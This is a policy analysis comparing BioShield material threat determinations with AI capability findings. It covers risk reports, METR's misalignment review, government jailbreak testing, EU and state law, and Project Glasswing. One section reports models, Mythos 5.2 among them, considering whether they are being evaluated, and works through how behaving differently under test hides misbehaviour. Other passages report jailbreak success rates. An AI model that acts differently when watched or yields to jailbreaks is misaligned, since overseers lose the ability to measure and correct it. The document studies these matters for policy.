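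A blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), compared the report's ratings with those of the previous edition. Two of the four ratings had risen, though neither went above "low". They covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and help with known chemical and biological weapons. According to the post, Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised the earlier rating in hindsight. A capability finding protects people only if the safeguards attached to it are running, and the company seems to have taken most of a year to notice that some were not.

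### METR agrees, for an uncomfortable reason

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about them. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage, and much less because of the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public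 evidence suggested.

The reason for the rating matters more here than the rating. Risk that is low because safeguards are strong can stay low, at least for a while, as models become more capable, but if it is low because the models lack the ability to do harm, somebody has to keep checking what they can do. METR's agreement was about the models of July 2026, and it gives little reassurance about more capable ones.

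Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a reviewer who knows the company has a veto may still write more cautiously.

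METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research. AI that speeds up the development of better AI could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

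Anthropic gave METR far more internal information for the November work. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was protecting information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers are in much the same position as with a classified material threat assessment, except that the secrets belong to a company.

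### Government testers without powers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for abilities relevant to national security, mainly hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. Developers give it access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent, which the company fixed within one business day.

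CAISI has published more about Chinese models than about unreleased American ones. In a September 2025 evaluation, it reported that the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it also tested. Results for American models more often appear in the developer's own system card, so the developer decides how much to include.

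Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does similar work on a larger scale. In a December 2025 report, it said it had tested more than 30 leading models over two years and had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, though finding them was getting harder. For one pair of models released six months apart, its experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one.

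A bad result creates no legal duty in either country. Neither body can require a company to hand over a model, delay its release or fix it. A developer that ignored a warning would risk its reputation and perhaps its access to government testers. That risk may persuade a careful company to act, but probably not a reckless one.

### A classified test for hacking ability

President Trump created something closer to a formal federal finding on 2 June 2026, in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack and set a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, makes the determination after consulting other officials.

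The designation has mild consequences. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and Trump specified that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. The order concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

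Officials had until 1 August to define a covered model (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The White House said it had met the deadline for the voluntary framework but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It had still not released the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

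Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside can catch a mistake, because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order is less clear about the director's role. Three departments jointly develop the test, and the sentence that gives the NSA director "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, to individual models or to both. Liu's concern holds under any of these readings, because every official involved works for the executive branch and the results are secret.

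Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's assessments. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have staff who can handle classified work. They would be less independent of the NSA, because it is part of the Defense Department, which is the main customer of several centres. Even so, a second team that could rerun the tests would probably find errors the first had missed.

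### Proposals in Congress

Two proposals from 2026 would go further than the order. In July, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, after what the Washington Examiner called an "unprecedented" hack by an OpenAI model (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under either, an official would have to decide which models were too dangerous, and that decision would have much harsher effects than a material threat determination.

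Other members want less drastic measures. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). A June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing the most advanced models. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

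### Europe counts the computing

The European Union has the most developed legal classification. Under its AI Act, a "general-purpose" model, one that can do many tasks, can be classified as posing systemic risk. This means a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

A model can enter the category in two ways. The law presumes that it belongs there if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is just over the threshold.

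The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to produce the evidence, and the Commission can reject the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's capabilities, size, training data and reach, among other things. The law presumes a large reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

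The computing threshold is easy to apply early because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts. But it is a crude measure of danger, since a model above the threshold could be harmless while a smaller one trained on carefully chosen biological data could be more dangerous. The power to designate is meant to cover such smaller models, although officials first have to learn that they exist.

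Once a model is classified, its developer is legally required to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Many developers have signed a voluntary code of practice as a way of complying, and it requires them to look specifically at four dangers, including CBRN weapons and hacking. Classification therefore leads developers to make more capability findings of their own. The legal duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

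### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the European figure, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The developer, rather than an official, assesses "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists expert-level help with a CBRN weapon as one of the causes.

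Large developers must publish the rules they use to assess and reduce such risks, summarise their assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also follow their published rules. If a company promised safeguards for every model above a certain threshold and then released one without them, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation.

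This gives the companies' voluntary findings limited legal force. A developer can still choose a high threshold, or change its rules as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A million dollars is also a small sum for a company with revenue of $500 million or more. A strict company may face more liability than a lax one, because it has made more promises it could break.

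New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so someone would have had to make a finding about each doubtful model. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. It will require developers to publish safety rules and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

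| Finding | Who makes it | Evidence | Standard of proof | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic | The company's tests of help with weapons | Could not rule out the capability | Classifiers and tighter security |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI | Written tests and expert opinion | Precaution, without definitive evidence | Safeguards for High capability |
| Low risk from misalignment, August 2026 | Anthropic, with a review by METR | Internal evidence, partly secret | Company's judgment | No outside body can block a release |
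| Test results from CAISI or the UK institute | Government testers | Direct tests of models | No fixed threshold | No legal duty |
| Covered frontier model | Director of the NSA | Classified tests of hacking | Secret threshold | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
| Systemic risk in the EU | Presumed by law, or designated by the Commission | Training computation, or capabilities and reach | More than 10²⁵ calculations unless the developer rebuts it, or the Commission's judgment | Binding duties and large fines |
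| Catastrophic risk in California | The developer | The developer's own assessment | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Published rules, reports to the state and fines of up to $1 million |

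## How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Material threat determinations and AI capability findings are both made before harm occurs, based on what something could do. Homeland Security made its determination about Marburg virus without waiting for an attack, and Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 without waiting for someone to build a weapon with it. Both kinds of finding rely on scenarios and can justify spending on defence while the likelihood of harm is unknown.

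A finding that leaves out likelihood is more useful for biology than for hacking. Cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, whereas biological attacks are rare, as Hersman observes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). An official deciding how much to spend on software security can consult years of records about break-ins, but nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted biological attacks.

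### A finding can outlive the model

AI models change much faster than pathogens. Plague bacteria are much the same in 2026 as they were in September 2006, when Homeland Security issued its plague determination. Pathogens do change, and drug-resistant anthrax has its own entry on the list. But Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had followed it with Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 by November. Homeland Security completed 17 threat assessments between 2004 and 2010, or fewer than three a year. At that pace, it could not have kept up with the Mythos models alone.

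A model can also become more useful to an attacker without changing itself. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses such improvements, which come from outside the model. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), for example, Anthropic offers qualifying security teams a "harness", a program that helps Claude map a body of code, start several agents to scan it and sort what they find. Someone who tested only the bare model would probably underestimate what a team could do with the harness.

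Both problems are smaller if the finding is about a capability instead of a model, for example the ability to find exploitable flaws in widely used software without expert help. A bank has to repair the same flaw whichever model an attacker used, just as a patient needs the same antitoxin whoever released the toxin. A finding that only starts spending on defence can be broader than companies' findings, which have to be about particular models because companies use them to decide which safeguards to put on a product.

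### The company holds the evidence

Because nobody owns anthrax, a scientist in a registered laboratory who doubts an official estimate of its infectious dose can run another experiment. But outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them.

Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The institute did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Access therefore depended on the company and changed between versions.

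HHS learned from VaxGen that a company can know much more than officials about the prospects of its own product. An AI developer's incentives are more mixed than VaxGen's were. A finding of danger can delay a model's release, but it also advertises the model's power. An AI developer can also supply both a hazard and a defense against it, which BioShield has never had to deal with in a company. Anthropic, for example, offers its business customers Claude Security, a tool for finding and fixing software flaws, so a finding about hacking could increase demand for that tool.

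### A model may notice the test

An AI model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test, while bacteria grow the same way whether or not a scientist is watching. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of research assistant inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. Such a test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use.

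On 2 December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model may consider that it is being tested without being sure of it, and neither necessarily changes what it does. But the effect on test results could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks a task is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see it misbehave in 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36% of runs. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55% of those, about seven times as often.

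Nobody outside Anthropic can replace these invented figures with real ones for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) examined the company's audit, which used tools for reading the model's internal states. According to the audit, the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. AISI has acknowledged that all the models in one of its evaluations could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked.

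Test awareness undermines findings about how a model *will* behave more than findings about what it *can* do. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, it has that ability, whether or not it detected the test. If it fails, it may have lacked the ability or held back. A positive capability finding is therefore much more dependable than a negative one. Likewise, intelligence that detects a terrorist plot is much more dependable than intelligence that finds none.

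### Buying defences or restricting the model

A material threat determination doesn't restrict anyone, while AI findings mostly lead to limits on the product. On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5, offline. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying that a narrow jailbreak had triggered it, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along.

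Limits on access work better for AI than for anthrax, because a company can withdraw a model as long as nobody else has a copy, while the government can't recall a bacterium that occurs naturally in soil. Withdrawing a model protects people only until someone else releases an equally capable one. Anthropic expected many companies to develop models like Mythos Preview soon.

The company used the time to start Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Glasswing is probably the closest thing in AI to a BioShield purchase, because a finding of danger led directly to work on defences. But one company identified the hazard, chose the remedy and decided who would receive it first.

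A developer that expects a finding to lead to restrictions also has a reason not to search too hard for danger. It would have less to fear from reporting a danger if the main result were public money for defence, but firms that sell defensive tools would then have a reason to encourage such reports.

### What would an AI countermeasure be?

For hacking, the countermeasure would mostly be software repair. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests using AI to build tools that can quickly patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers use AI to exploit them.

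Unlike a vaccine, a software patch costs almost nothing to copy and does not expire. Stockpiling a patch for an emergency would make no sense, because computers remain vulnerable until their owners install it. Releasing a patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone who delays installing it at greater risk. A government would do better to pay for people who can write, test and install patches than to buy a fixed number of patches.

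Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one possible countermeasure against biological weapons. A supplier checks the requested sequence against those of dangerous organisms, and may also check the customer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* notes that the government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening. That gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but a plotter using private money could still look for a supplier that doesn't.

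Vaccines and drugs against the agent itself are the other obvious choice, and BioShield can already buy many of them. If an AI model helped a beginner produce anthrax, patients would need the same medicines as after any other anthrax attack. Homeland Security would need to revise its terrorism risk assessment because an attack would have become more likely, but would not need a new determination for anthrax.

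AI could also help someone design an agent that no existing medicine treats. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security distinguishes language models, which mainly increase the number of people who could make a bioweapon, from specialised biological models, some of which could also increase the maximum harm a bioweapon could cause. BioShield is much better suited to the first danger, because officials cannot name an agent that nobody has designed. Broader defences, such as better disease surveillance, would be more useful against the second. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense called for investment in AI-enabled surveillance and diagnostics, as well as medical countermeasures.

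The BioShield approach works badly when the danger is a model that pursues aims of its own. Defenders can fix a particular program or vaccinate against a particular germ, but a model with many abilities could cause harm in ways nobody had prepared for. Stronger defences would still close off some of its options. The rest of the work would be monitoring and training the model, which is mainly its developer's job.

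### Proposals for funding AI defences

No published proposal appears to use BioShield or BARDA as a template for AI, with an official threat finding that unlocks reserved money. Several proposals include parts of this arrangement.

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* would require developers of advanced models to report the results of dangerous-capability tests to the Commerce Department. Particular agencies would then lead working groups to reduce the risks. A longer paper on the same idea, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), acknowledges that the category of "defenders" is poorly specified in practice, which is a problem because a warning is of limited use until someone is responsible for acting on it.

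Other proposals focus on funding. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls on governments, philanthropists and companies to fund organisations that help society withstand AI's effects, including new ones if necessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the market may provide too little of this work because the benefits spread across society, so no single organisation has enough reason to pay for it. It lists several remedies, including an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet. BioShield's contracts do much the same thing, but the *Report* does not tie the promise to an official finding.

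The largest sum it mentions is the $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected with OpenAI, pledged to causes that include technical solutions for AI resilience. Even a fraction of that could pay for a great deal of defensive work, but Congress has no say in the foundation's priorities.

*Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) mentions BARDA and recommends regular exercises covering every step from detecting a biological threat to delivering a treatment. These exercises would improve the existing drug system, and perhaps reveal whether medicines could reach patients in time, but they would not extend the system to software.

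### A hypothetical AI determination

The design in the table is a thought experiment that adapts BioShield's main parts to AI. Its time limits and dollar figures are invented.

| Part | BioShield | Hypothetical AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Homeland Security | CAISI, with intelligence agencies |
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Standard | Material threat sufficient to affect national security | The same, for a capability that independent testers have demonstrated |
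| Who chooses the remedy | HHS | Homeland Security for software, HHS for biology |
| Notice | Prompt notice to Congress | Notice to Congress within 14 days, with a public summary |
| Money | Special Reserve Fund, now funded yearly | $300 million, available for three years |
| Expiry | None | 18 months, renewable after a new assessment |

CAISI is a natural assessor because it already tests models for the Commerce Department, but it would need access to secret intelligence and a legal right to examine any model that might have the capability. Hersman proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center", where the government and AI companies would share classified information and the government could test models. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a new institution that could also be the assessor.

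Hersman wants companies to help govern the fusion centre and wants to bar regulators from using the companies' threat data to punish them. That protection could encourage companies to be frank, and it would fit a finding that leads only to spending. But a company should not vote on whether its own model is dangerous. In the hypothetical design, companies would provide evidence and comments, and the Commerce Secretary would make the finding.

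The standard for AI needs more detail than BioShield's. Officials could publish a reference scenario, such as an attack that shuts down emergency care for a million people for a week, and ask whether the AI capability makes it feasible. They would not have to estimate how likely the attack is. Testers would have to demonstrate the capability, because failing to rule it out is a good reason for a developer to add safeguards but a weak reason to spend public money.

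A second department would choose the remedy, which keeps one of BioShield's better features. For software, that would be Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks and essential services. CISA could decide that existing defences were adequate and buy nothing. Because a summary would be public, companies would not have to infer the determination from other records, as they did with the coronavirus one.

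### Trying the design on software flaws

If the system had existed when Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, demonstrating the capability would have been fairly easy. According to Anthropic, by 22 May the model had completed both of AISI's simulated multistep cyberattacks, and the company and its partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. In wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, the model found a flaw that would let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website.

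Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious in open-source software. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. The Commerce Secretary could reasonably have made a determination within weeks, and CISA could have chosen software repair almost immediately.

The money would probably have been enough too. Anthropic projected that its scans had already found nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws, and said that a patch took two weeks on average. If each patch took a developer two weeks of full-time work, which is probably too pessimistic, patching all 3,900 would take 150 person-years. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, that comes to $30 million, a tenth of the hypothetical fund and less than 4% of BioShield's 2026 budget.

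The process stalls when somebody has to accept the repairs. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The company expected more patches soon because most reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In November, the security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes against 37,966 findings. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes since September.

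Those figures undercount the fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic had also warned that it was probably missing some open-source patches. But even ten times as many fixes would have dealt with less than 6% of the findings.

Organisations fix flaws much faster when they control the code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who have to understand each report and make sure a patch does not break something else. CISA could pay for help with this work, but it could not make maintainers trust patches from people they do not know.

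Installing the patches is the next obstacle. Hendrix and Faler (2026) reported in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America had brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws that Mythos had found. They also described outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration within about a week in November, which suggested that hurried patches were breaking systems. A hospital that installs a patch immediately risks shutting down its own equipment, but testing the patch first leaves it exposed to attackers for longer.

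The government already has a body to coordinate this work. President Trump's June order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to check reported flaws, set priorities and distribute patches, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. It mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them, and at its launch the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

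A determination would add money and a deadline to this arrangement. CISA could pay maintainers for several years and fund laboratories that test patches before hospitals and banks install them. Federal agencies could require their suppliers to fix serious flaws within a set time. These measures would shorten the delays, but the government would still depend on many people it does not employ. HHS has less of this problem when it buys a vaccine for the stockpile, because nobody has to take the vaccine until there is an attack.

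### Objections to an AI determination

Critics could say that officials would exaggerate the threat. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers were known to have exploited only two. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the company's data and objected to its "trust us" attitude.

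The small number of known exploits is weak evidence against a determination, because a determination is about capability and Glasswing was meant to fix flaws before attackers could use them. The rejected curl reports matter more because they are evidence of how well the model works. They come from only one project, and the outside reviewers confirmed about 90% of the findings they checked. Still, the contrast between the two results is a good reason to require testers who neither work for the developer nor sell security products.

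Secrecy is harder to avoid. Some of it is justified, as with the classified hacking test in the June order. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Neither reason justifies keeping the general standard secret, or the fact that officials have made a finding.

Researchers who find a software flaw normally keep the details private for 90 days so that the software's maintainers can fix it, and then disclose them. The government could likewise release most of the evidence for a determination after a fixed period, and withhold only the parts it could show Congress were still dangerous.

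The list of capabilities could also become entrenched, as the BioShield list has. On rebuilding.tech, Swett and Patel argue that the Mansfield Amendment of 1973 held back basic research by confining the Pentagon's research agency to defence-related projects. A fund tied to a few named AI capabilities could likewise miss the next danger. The 18-month expiry date would help officials remove old entries but not add new ones. A small share of the fund could therefore be set aside for capabilities not yet on the list.

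An expiry date on a determination could deter vaccine developers, but it matters much less for software repair, which may take weeks or months. Signed contracts would continue after the determination lapsed, and vaccines could remain under the existing BioShield rules.

The last objection is that the process would be too slow for AI. Homeland Security took months to make a determination about SARS-CoV-2 while the virus was spreading. Naming a capability instead of a model would help, because officials would not have to start again with every release. Earlier access to models would also help, and the Foundation for American Innovation wants selected federal defenders to have standing access to the most advanced models before, or close to, their release.

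The government can act quickly, since it launched Gold Eagle six weeks after the June order. But Hendrix and Faler report that the number of software flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. A faster finding would have let repairs start sooner, but it would have done little to increase the number of flaws maintainers could fix each week.
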